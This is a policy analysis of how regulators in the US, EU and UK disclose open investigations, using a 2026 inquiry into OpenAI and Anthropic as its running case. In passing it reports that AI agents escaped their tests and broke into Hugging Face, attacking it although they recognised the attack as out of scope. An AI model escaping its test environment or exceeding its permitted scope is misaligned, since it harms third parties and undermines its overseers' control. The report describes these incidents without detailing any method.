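The manufacturers ran the EAGLES drug trial, and Pfizer had a large financial interest in it. But the FDA had publicly required the trial, reviewed the results and put them before an advisory committee, where Pfizer and the agency presented differing interpretations. Doctors knew who had produced the data and heard a second interpretation of it.

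Speaking early can also make a conflict of interest worse if the company uses the statement to judge itself, as Anthropic did when it classed its incidents as mainly operational failures. Anthropic would have lost little by waiting to classify them until METR had seen the evidence.

### Telling affected parties first

Computer security has a middle course between silence and immediate publication, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. If the finder published first, attackers would learn about the flaw before users had a fix.

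Deadlines stop the maker from delaying indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the date the deadline expires about a week after reporting a flaw. It gives no technical details at that point, so users know that a problem exists and attackers learn little.

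OpenAI broadly followed this order with the software its agents had exploited. It told the maker first and named the product publicly about three weeks later.

Telling the maker before the public stops working once attackers know as much as the maker. In late 2021 a researcher privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a software component used by a huge number of websites. Attackers were exploiting it within days, and once the details spread in December, defenders needed a public warning immediately. Private notice also fails if the maker won't act, or if the affected people are too numerous or hard to reach. Hugging Face, for example, could hardly have protected everyone who used its site through private messages.

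A tendency to break out of tests may appear in AI agents from several developers, and no single company can fix it for all of them the way a software maker can fix a flaw in its own product. If it does, the other developers are affected parties too. OpenAI could tell them about the escape without publishing the exact method, and that was enough for Anthropic to check its own tests.

### Where both sides agree

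Even accident investigators, who enforce silence on companies, can recommend urgent action before their final report. The FDA goes further by publishing suspicions. The early statements that fit both approaches meet four conditions:

- The danger is continuing. Patients were still taking Chantix, and Hugging Face users still had tokens that might have been stolen.
- The audience can do something about it, such as calling a doctor or replacing a token. Tesla defended its April 2018 statement on safety grounds, but it gave drivers nothing to do.
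- The speaker states how confident they are and what evidence would point the other way, as the FDA did when it mentioned nicotine withdrawal.
- The speaker promises an update, and delivers it even when the news is dull or embarrassing.

The Chantix notice met all four conditions, and the later warnings still did harm. The FDA had promised an update without giving a date, and it never said what evidence would lead it to withdraw the warning. Desai and colleagues recommend that health services weigh a drug's possible harm against its known benefit when they respond to an early warning. A regulator could help by stating in the warning what people lose if they overreact, and by setting a date on which it must either justify the warning again or remove it.

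## What do American regulators say about open investigations?

The FDA tells patients what it suspects because they can act on the warning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose investigations can end in a lawsuit, normally won't even confirm that it is investigating a company. It made an exception for its 2026 inquiry into AI developers, but it put only a few sentences on the record, and most other details came from anonymous sources.

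### The FTC and the AI developers

The New York Post reported the inquiry on 30 September, citing a senior FTC official, and a spokesperson confirmed it the same day. According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, the official told the Post that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had opened the inquiry a few weeks earlier. The official added that the FTC was not telling the companies to stop building superintelligence.

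Accounts differ on when the FTC inquiry began. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) put the start in the summer, while The Indian Express' source dated the first steps to before OpenAI's July disclosure. Both could be true if staff made informal inquiries before the formal opening. Nobody at the FTC has explained the timing on the record, so readers can't tell what prompted the inquiry.

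On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands. Axios learned of this from an unnamed source, and a spokesperson then confirmed it to CBS News but declined to say more. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* wrongly added that the FTC could compel the companies to testify before Congress. The FTC's lawyers take testimony under these demands in private, and only Congress can summon witnesses to its hearings.

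The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October. Curi (2026) reported this in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. This time the spokesperson gave a little more detail, saying that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

By early November the public record looked like this:

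| Subject | What the FTC confirmed | What unnamed people said | What nobody had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigation | It exists and covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | It covers the whole industry | Which events prompted it |
| Documents | Subpoenas went to Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer-protection violations | Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Which practices might be illegal |
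| Testimony | Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies received demands | The FTC wanted to question top executives at both companies | The names, the dates, and whether OpenAI's executives had received a demand |
| METR | Nothing | It is part of the inquiry | Whether the FTC suspects it of anything |
| Outcome | No lawsuit or other formal action | The inquiry should not hinder the AI race | Whether the FTC had found a violation |

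Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported most of these gaps.

An unnamed "senior FTC official" spoke to the Post and Reuters, and confirmed the inquiry for ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An official who speaks to several newsrooms on one day has probably been authorised to do so. The Indian Express' source, who discussed a confidential investigation, sounds more like a leaker. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* usefully separated what the FTC had confirmed from what Axios' source had claimed.

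METR, which examined OpenAI's agents after the breach, has the most reason to complain about this way of releasing information. Reuters reported that the FTC would examine METR too, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The headline of Capelouto and Gold (2026), *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, listed METR alongside the companies as though all three were suspects. The FTC more likely wanted METR as a witness, because it can demand evidence from people it doesn't suspect and its consumer-protection powers mainly cover for-profit businesses. A spokesperson could have clarified this in one sentence. Other researchers may now be more reluctant to examine a company's next incident.

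### What FTC staff may reveal

The FTC Act, the law that created the agency, limits disclosure in three ways:

- Documents and testimony that the FTC obtains by compulsion are confidential. Staff can share them with congressional committees and with other law enforcement agencies that agree to protect them, but normally not with the public.
- The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.
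- An employee who makes public information that the FTC has obtained, without the commission's authority, commits a crime. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $5,000 fine.

The criminal penalty would not apply to an official the commission had authorised to brief reporters anonymously. It may also not cover someone who reveals only that an investigation exists, since the commission did not obtain that fact from anyone.

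These limits bind only the agency, so the company is free to announce that it has received a demand. If the company asks the commission to narrow or cancel the demand, the inquiry usually becomes public anyway, because the FTC puts such petitions on its public record.

Under a policy the FTC revised in 1998, its staff normally do not say whether an investigation exists. The agency may confirm one in limited circumstances, chiefly when the company has already disclosed it in a press release or a government filing. Anthropic disclosed an FTC investigation in the filing for its public share offering, where it warned that the investigation could bring large costs and changes to the design of its models.

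The FTC has also confirmed investigations because the public was already paying close attention. After the credit-reporting company Equifax lost the personal data of more than 140 million people in 2017, an FTC spokesperson said the agency didn't usually comment on open investigations but was confirming this one because of "intense public interest". The AI inquiry fits that precedent.

Public statements about an open investigation usually come from the company. When reporters asked about an FTC investigation of Microsoft in March 2025, a company spokesman said Microsoft was cooperating, and the FTC did not respond, according to Fortune (2025). Investigations also commonly become public through leaks. OpenAI's first FTC inquiry became public in July 2023 when The Washington Post obtained the agency's 20-page letter. Sam Altman complained that starting with a leak "does not help build trust".

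The FTC is much more open when it studies an industry. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a report even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In 2024 the FTC publicly named the five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that it had ordered to explain their AI partnerships. Its announcement of a later study of AI companion chatbots quoted Ferguson. On 28 October 2026, two days after the demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives, the FTC sent orders to nine companies about how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

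Naming a company in a study does less harm than naming it in an investigation, because the FTC isn't accusing it of anything. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because a study can still imply criticism and the FTC can open a case based on its findings. Ferguson, for example, said the pricing study would scrutinise the "opaque methodology" that some companies may be using.

### The Justice Department's rule

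Federal prosecutors and the FBI work under a stricter default. Under the Justice Department's manual, they should not answer questions about whether an investigation exists or comment on its progress before charges are public. With a senior official's approval, they may confirm an investigation when a community needs reassurance that someone is looking into a matter, or release information when this is necessary to protect public safety.

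Under this rule, the FBI's refusal to comment on the Hugging Face breach in July was routine. A spokesperson who denied some investigations and declined to comment on others would soon reveal which ones were real.

In July 2016, James Comey, then the FBI's director, made the kind of statement the rule is meant to prevent. He announced that he would recommend no charges against Hillary Clinton over her private email server, but called her and her colleagues "extremely careless". Because she was not charged, Clinton had no trial at which to answer that criticism. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2018 that Comey had no persuasive reason for departing from the department's policies.

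Prosecutors speak more freely once they have filed charges, but even then department rules tell them not to give opinions on the defendant's guilt.

### Road-safety investigators publish the opening

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, routinely announces its investigations. When its staff open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, they post a summary online. The summary names the manufacturer and models, describes the alleged defect, and gives the estimated number of vehicles involved and the number of crashes or complaints behind the allegation. If the evidence still points to a defect, the staff move to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. They also post notices when they begin that analysis and when they close the case.

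In August 2021 NHTSA opened an evaluation of Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. The evaluation covered about 765,000 cars, and the agency's summary listed 17 injuries and one death. Tesla's shares fell about 4% on the day the summary became public. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, although the company did not accept the agency's analysis. NHTSA closed the investigation the following April and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

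The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has treated driverless taxis the same way. It opened an evaluation of Waymo in May 2024, after 22 reports of the company's cars hitting objects such as gates or appearing to break traffic rules, and closed it in July 2025 after Waymo recalled its software.

In the Tesla case, shareholders lost money on an allegation more than two years before the recall. But in its opening summary, NHTSA claimed only what it could support that day. It said that crashes had happened and that it was looking into them, and left the cause for later. The summary also gave owners a chance to be more careful around emergency vehicles and to report problems.

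The FTC deals mostly with deception, where early publicity is less useful than in safety cases. A customer who hears that the FTC suspects a company of misleading advertising can do little except distrust the company. The AI inquiry covers both safety and deception, since the FTC asked for documents about safety incidents as well as marketing.

### State attorneys general and the press conference

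Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and an attorney general who announces an investigation of a large technology company gets attention for it. State law often protects the confidentiality of the documents that attorneys general collect, but they can usually still say that they are collecting them.

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared on the social network X. On 14 January, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI. He called the reports "shocking", urged the company to act immediately, and said his office would determine whether and how it had broken the law.

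Hours after Bonta announced his investigation, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Two days after the announcement, Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing and distributing the material. His announcement was not the only pressure on X to make the change. Britain's online safety regulator had opened its own investigation that week, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

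Speaking early was easier to justify in the xAI investigation than in the Hugging Face breach. Anyone could see the images on X, so Bonta needed no documents from xAI to know they existed. He left the legal question open, and the victims were still being harmed. When AI agents escape during a company's internal test, the attorney general depends on the company's logs even for the basic facts.

An announcement can also count against the official who makes it. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations of Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, after it reported in November 2023 that X was placing advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Federal courts blocked both investigations on free-speech grounds, according to *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault* (Sullum, 2026). Texas' attorney general, Ken Paxton, had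 announced his investigation in a press release that attacked "radical left-wing organizations", which made it hard for him to argue that the investigation wasn't political.

### The Cinderella cases

The leading American cases on what a regulator may say about an open matter involve Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools. In the 1960s the FTC accused the school of misleading advertising, including claims that its courses would qualify women to become airline stewardesses. The FTC issued a press release about its complaint, and the school asked a court to stop the agency from issuing such releases, arguing that the publicity would punish it before anyone had decided the case.

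In 1968, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the school's argument. It held that the FTC could "alert the public to suspected violations of the law by factual press releases" once it had reason to believe that a company was breaking the law. The release had described the charges without presenting them as proven.

Meanwhile the FTC's own hearing examiner had heard the evidence and dismissed all the charges. FTC staff appealed to the commissioners, who act as prosecutors when they approve a complaint and as judges when they decide an appeal. While that appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech asking newspaper publishers what they thought of carrying ads that promised fortunes from growing mushrooms in the basement, or a job as an airline hostess for "attending a charm school".

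Dixon did not name Cinderella. The commissioners, including Dixon, then ruled against the school on six charges. In 1970 the appeals court threw the decision out and sent the case back for the commissioners to reconsider without him. It found that a disinterested observer could conclude that Dixon had "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" before hearing the case. It also criticised the commissioners for setting aside the evidence from the hearing. Courts had already overturned two FTC decisions because Dixon took part in them.

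The two rulings are consistent. The FTC could publicly announce its accusations against the school because people understand that an accuser may be wrong, but Dixon could not hint at the outcome while he was one of the judges.

### Ferguson's remarks in September

On 25 September, five days before the public learned of the AI inquiry, Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin that he would resist describing AI agents as if they had wills of their own, and suggested that the developers who instruct them should be liable for any harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He said companies had described their systems as acting beyond human control, but later reviews of the records showed that the systems had been following instructions. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) presented the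 remarks as a warning to the companies.

Ferguson's view of liability is a legal opinion, which regulators often give. His remark about the records is riskier because it makes a factual claim about incidents that his agency was probably examining, and the audience didn't know there was an investigation. It also fits poorly with METR's findings that nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face and that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope. Ferguson could reply that the agents had been told to solve a hacking test and were trying to pass it, but the records alone are not enough to confirm or rule out that interpretation.

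Like Dixon, Ferguson named no company in the remarks that The Straits Times reported. Whether a company could use the remarks against him depends on where the FTC brings a case. If it files a complaint in its own tribunal, Ferguson could end up as a judge, and the Cinderella test would apply. Disqualifying him would be awkward, since only he and one other commissioner voted on the pricing study in October. If the FTC sues in federal court, an independent judge decides the case and the commissioners act only as prosecutors. Largely for this reason, a federal judge in 2022 rejected Facebook's claim that earlier public criticism by Lina Khan, then the chair, had tainted the FTC's decision to sue it.

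Ferguson also co-leads a White House AI task force, according to Infobae, so he will have many more occasions to talk about these companies while his staff investigate them.

### Media Matters v. FTC

Media Matters argued that officials' remarks showed why the FTC had opened an investigation.

In November 2024, when Ferguson was an ordinary commissioner hoping to become chairman, he publicly agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's complaint about an "orchestrated advertiser boycott" of X. He also promised to investigate collusion over such boycotts and boasted of "standing up" to the "radical left". As chairman, he hired several outspoken critics of Media Matters as senior staff. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand for a long list of records, including financial records and journalistic material. Sullum reports that the FTC gave no reason until after Media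 Matters had sued, when it said it was investigating "potentially unlawful advertiser boycotts".

To win a retaliation claim, Media Matters had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech caused the response. Causation is usually the hardest to prove, because officials rarely admit to a bad motive. In this case, the judge could draw on public statements by Ferguson and his staff.

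In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the demand with a preliminary injunction and found that "retaliatory animus" had motivated the investigation, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). At this stage she had to decide only what Media Matters was likely to prove. In October the appeals court refused to suspend her order, and two of its judges found that the FTC had not shown it was likely to win.

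The appeals court heard the full argument in April 2026 but never ruled. The FTC first tried to withdraw its appeal and then settled. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*, reports that the FTC promised never to send Media Matters a similar demand again. In The National Memo's *Fight, Don't Fold*, Media Matters' president adds that the FTC withdrew the original demand and stated in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation. He calls this a complete victory. The settlement ended the case for Media Matters but left no final ruling on whether the FTC had broken the law.

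Days before the settlement, the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that was fighting a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general. Media Matters said the decision supported its view that a court can block an FTC demand before the agency tries to enforce it (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). If that view is right, a company that receives a demand can challenge it in court before the agency tries to enforce it, and can use what officials have said about the company as evidence.

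No public evidence suggests that the FTC is retaliating against AI developers for their speech. But Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny to continue, which gives it good reason to record officials' remarks.

A regulator that says nothing can still be accused of political motives. The FTC also sent a demand in May 2025 to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, and never publicly specified the legal basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). Critics inferred a political motive from the silence. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages before it went to court. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, but in October the appeals court in Washington was still questioning NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ.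 Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

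## What do European and British regulators say about open investigations?

The European Commission has said more about its AI inquiries than the FTC has. By December 2026, it had confirmed that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks, and a commissioner had described the questions in some detail, even though there was no formal case. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and investment firms, normally keeps its investigations secret, while Ofcom, which regulates online safety, normally announces them.

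### How the Commission's account developed

The Commission said little at first. On 30 July, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, that Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach had been "silence". The next day, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed the Commission before going public, and that it would see whether to follow up "more formally". It could not yet do so, because its power to enforce the AI Act against these developers began on 2 August.

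The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act, sent its first requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers have to answer by a deadline and risk a fine for wrong or misleading answers. One set of requests covered safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

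The Commission announced its requests for information on 1 September without naming the recipients. Its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and took the incidents very seriously, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Most of the requests were about copyright, although that headline links them all to the summer's incidents.

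Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she mentioned requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" without naming a company, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

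In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen told four journalists that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second, more specific set of questions the previous Friday. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's December report dated the questions about the hacks to October. Virkkunen's date is more likely to be right, since she was speaking on the record three days after the date she gave. KultureGeek, a French technology site, also counts two requests to each company and says the replies arrived on 24 November.

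In Lisbon, Virkkunen also said the Commission lacked an overall picture because companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. Either remark could describe a breach of the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to monitor them and report serious incidents. When ECO asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, she said yes. She had also mentioned incidents elsewhere, so readers could not tell whether the cases learned of from the press involved those two companies or others.

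### What "only sent requests" means

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", which was accurate whether or not the sources were right. Confirming the plan would have meant announcing a step the Commission had not yet taken, and a denial might soon have proved false.

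The table below lists the stages. No AI case had passed the second stage by early December, so the last three rows are based on what the Commission does in cases against online platforms.

| Stage | What the Commission may do | What it says in public |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Ask questions that a company may decline to answer | That it is in touch with the company |
| Request for information | Demand documents and explanations | That it has sent requests, and sometimes to whom |
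| Formal proceedings | Build a case for a fine | The company's name and the duties at issue, with a note that the outcome is open |
| Preliminary findings | Make a provisional accusation, which the company can answer | A summary of the accusation |
| Decision | Fine the company or close the case | The result and the main reasons |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for cases against developers of general-purpose AI models. Under this regulation, a request for information restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine. The Commission can also order urgent measures before it opens any proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, shows a breach of the AI Act.

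The word "investigation" causes more confusion. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU "is investigating" both companies, when it had only sent requests for information. Constantin repeated the claim three days later and noted that her outlet had not verified it. Euronews' wording was reasonable, because the preamble to the procedural regulation mentions that the Commission can "undertake investigations" before it opens proceedings. But Virkkunen reserved the word for a later stage when she told ECO that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations could follow. An official can avoid the problem by naming the stage, as the spokesperson did in December.

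### What officials have to keep secret

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids commissioners and their staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, such as a company's costs and business relations, even after they leave office.

The AI Act has its own confidentiality rule, Article 78. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, it requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, and to protect trade secrets and source code in particular. The copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also requires them to protect investigations, audits and the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the purpose is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between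 EU and national authorities, so the rule serves investigators as well as companies.

These duties apply to what officials learn from a company and much less to the officials' own actions. Virkkunen could therefore reveal that she had sent questions and to whom, but could not publish the answers. The FTC normally keeps quiet about its own actions too. In competition cases, the Commission usually announces that its inspectors have raided companies and names the industry, but not the companies.

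Experts the Commission appoints to test a model are under tighter limits than METR was. They have to keep sensitive information confidential, and while METR could negotiate with OpenAI over what to publish, they would have to leave that decision largely to the Commission.

The procedural regulation has no article on announcing that a case has opened. In competition cases, a 2004 regulation allows the Commission to publicise an opening if it tells the companies first. The procedural regulation does not guarantee AI developers this advance notice, or guarantee that the public will hear about an opening at all. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision, but the procedural regulation does not require it to publicise that decision. An investigation could therefore make the news without the public learning that the company was cleared.

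Developers can see the Commission's file only after they receive its preliminary findings. They then have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. If the Commission announces that it has opened an investigation, the developer may have to answer questions from customers and investors for months before learning what evidence the Commission holds.

### How the Commission announced the Grok case

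On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against X over the sexualised images that people were making with Grok, and it announced the case the same day. It opened the case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to find out whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

When the Commission announced its proceedings against X, it included its standard sentence that opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome. It also said that the risks "seem to have materialised". These statements are compatible because the harm was visible while X's legal responsibility for it was still undecided.

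Virkkunen's own comment in the announcement was less careful. She said the investigation would determine whether X had met its obligations or had treated the rights of European citizens as "collateral damage of its service". She made the accusation conditional, as California's attorney general did when he served his subpoena on OpenAI. Although a lawyer would notice this, most readers would remember the phrase "collateral damage".

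Virkkunen also discussed the Grok investigation in an interview that month. *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules* (Grobe, 2026) reports that in the same interview she asked Washington to treat differences over regulation respectfully. Discussing an open case alongside a diplomatic dispute makes it easier for the company to call the case political. Bloomberg noted in December that President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension.

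The standard sentence is legally correct, since the Commission can close a case without a fine. But it probably affects readers as little as a judge's instruction to ignore the news affects jurors. It also has to cover long investigations. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and still hadn't decided the part on illegal content when it added Grok more than two years later.

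### Reassurance and legal opinions

Officials can also reassure people before the evidence is in. In early October Regnier told AFP, "You can feel safe at home in Europe", and credited the EU's safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A month later the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Regnier could have described the safeguards without promising that people were safe.

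In the same report, Regnier addressed whether the AI Act covers testing, the legal question most likely to decide any case against the two companies. The Act exempts some research and testing, and the break-ins happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argued that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Lawyers quoted by Constantin also said that the exemption means the Act does not cover testing. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

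The spokesman's statement seems proper, because developers need to know how the regulator reads the law, and a court can disagree later. He spoke about developers in general and did not say that either company had lost control in a way that met his test. If the Commission brings a case, though, the companies' lawyers will say that it had decided the question before hearing from the companies.

### The presumption of innocence

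Courts developed the main European limits on what officials may say about criminal suspects. On 29 December 1976, senior French police officers held a press conference with the interior minister about the murder of Jean de Broglie, a member of parliament. One officer said that Patrick Allenet de Ribemont, whom the police had just arrested, was an instigator of the killing. Allenet de Ribemont spent about two months in custody, and a judge dropped the case against him in 1980.

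In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France had violated Allenet de Ribemont's right to be presumed innocent. The police had declared him guilty, which encouraged the public to believe it and prejudged the facts before a court had considered them. France argued that only courts could infringe the presumption of innocence, but the judges held that other public authorities could too. Officials may inform the public about a criminal investigation, provided they use "all the discretion and circumspection necessary". France had to pay him two million francs.

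Under EU Directive 2016/343 on the presumption of innocence, public authorities must not refer to a suspect as guilty until a court has convicted that person. Authorities may still release information when the investigation or the public interest strictly requires it.

The directive would not help OpenAI or Anthropic. It protects only natural persons, meaning human beings, because EU legislators thought it was too early to set common rules for companies. It also covers only criminal proceedings, and AI Act cases are administrative. It would still protect an engineer at either company whom prosecutors suspected of a crime.

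EU case law gives companies some protection. The EU's highest court held in 1999 that the presumption of innocence applies to competition cases, because they can end in large fines. The maximum fine for an AI developer is at least €15 million, so a court would probably extend the same protection to AI Act cases. No court had yet ruled on this.

By this standard Virkkunen's October remarks are probably safe. She told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and that there was clearly a danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. She did not say that OpenAI or Anthropic had done so. But she named both companies in the same interview, and commissioners decide on fines together. Paul Rand Dixon, the FTC chairman whose remarks about charm schools helped to overturn a decision, had not named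 a company in those remarks.

### The Volkswagen leak

In January 1998 the Commission fined Volkswagen 102 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for obstructing sales by its Italian dealers to customers from other countries. Newspapers had printed the size of the fine before the commissioners adopted the decision. Volkswagen argued in court, among other things, that the leak had made the decision unlawful.

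The court strongly criticised the Commission in *Volkswagen v. Commission* (case T-62/98, 2000). It held that professional secrecy covers a proposed penalty until the Commission has formally approved and announced it. The Commission had damaged Volkswagen's standing, breached its duty of good administration and failed to respect the presumption of innocence by letting the company learn of its penalty from the press.

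The judges still held that the leak was not a reason to annul the decision, because Volkswagen could not show that the decision would have been different without it. They cut the fine to €90 million for unrelated reasons, and a higher court upheld the judgment in 2003.

This rule makes it hard to punish a leak, even one that is easy to condemn. A company can rarely prove what commissioners would have decided without the leak, especially since leaks tend to come when the decision is nearly ready. But annulling every leaked decision would be worse, because anyone who wanted a case to fail could leak the decision to the press. The other remedies are weak. A company can sue the Commission for damages, but it has to prove that the leak caused a loss.

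Bloomberg's December report is a milder example because its sources discussed a plan to open proceedings, whereas the Volkswagen leak disclosed a penalty. If the Commission later fines either AI company, the report will almost certainly not affect the result in court.

The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, can assess officials' conduct without deciding whether it changed the outcome. In 2015 she criticised Joaquín Almunia, a former competition commissioner, for remarks that gave the impression he had reached a view on the bank Crédit Agricole before a cartel investigation ended. She could not stop the case, and the Commission fined the bank the following year.

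### The FCA's plan to name firms

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has recently tested how much publicity about investigations financial companies and politicians will accept. The FCA's long-standing policy was to announce an investigation only in exceptional circumstances, for example to protect consumers or bring forward witnesses. Under this exception, it announced an inquiry in March 2023 into how the London Metal Exchange had handled turmoil in the nickel market.

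In February 2024 the FCA proposed to replace its "exceptional circumstances" test for announcing investigations with a public interest test, and to name firms more often. It wanted to deter similar conduct by other firms, show the public that it was acting, and encourage witnesses and whistleblowers to contact it. It argued that firms could learn from an announcement while the problem was current, instead of years later when the FCA issued a fine. The FCA would have given firms one business day's notice before naming them.

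Opponents relied heavily on the FCA's own record. By their count, about 65% of the investigations it closed ended with no enforcement action. If that rate held for the cases it announced, the FCA would name roughly two firms it never punished for every one it did. Critics added that investigations often last years, and customers and lenders might leave a firm before it could clear its name.

The figure is a good argument against naming firms routinely, but a weaker one than the critics claimed. The FCA would have selected which cases to announce, and the strongest cases might have ended in action more often. A closed case also doesn't mean nothing was wrong. American companies under SEC investigation tended to lag the stock market even though few were penalised. The FCA intended to announce closures as well, but by then the firm might already have lost business.

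Sixteen trade associations wrote to the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, to oppose the plan, and he publicly urged the FCA to reconsider. Parliament had recently told the FCA to take account of Britain's international competitiveness, and critics argued that the plan would drive business abroad. In November 2024 the FCA proposed a revised version that would give firms ten business days' notice and include harm to the firm among the factors it would weigh. A House of Lords committee was still critical in February 2025.

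The FCA gave up the public interest test in March 2025, citing a lack of consensus, and kept the exceptional circumstances test. It adopted three less controversial changes that June:

- It can confirm an investigation that has already become public, for example because the firm disclosed it.
- It can name businesses suspected of operating without the authorisation they need, so that consumers can avoid them.
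- It can publish more about the issues it is investigating without naming the firms.

Each change avoids the main objection. A firm that has already disclosed an investigation loses little when the FCA confirms it, and savers can act on a warning about an unauthorised business. Anonymous summaries work in finance because thousands of firms could be the subject, but in AI a reader could guess the developer from a brief description of the incident.

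### Ofcom's practice

Ofcom usually publishes a notice when it opens a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content. The notice names the company and lists the duties it may have broken. Ofcom can withhold the name when publishing it would do harm. In April 2025 it announced an investigation of an online suicide forum without naming the forum, because doing so could have sent vulnerable people there.

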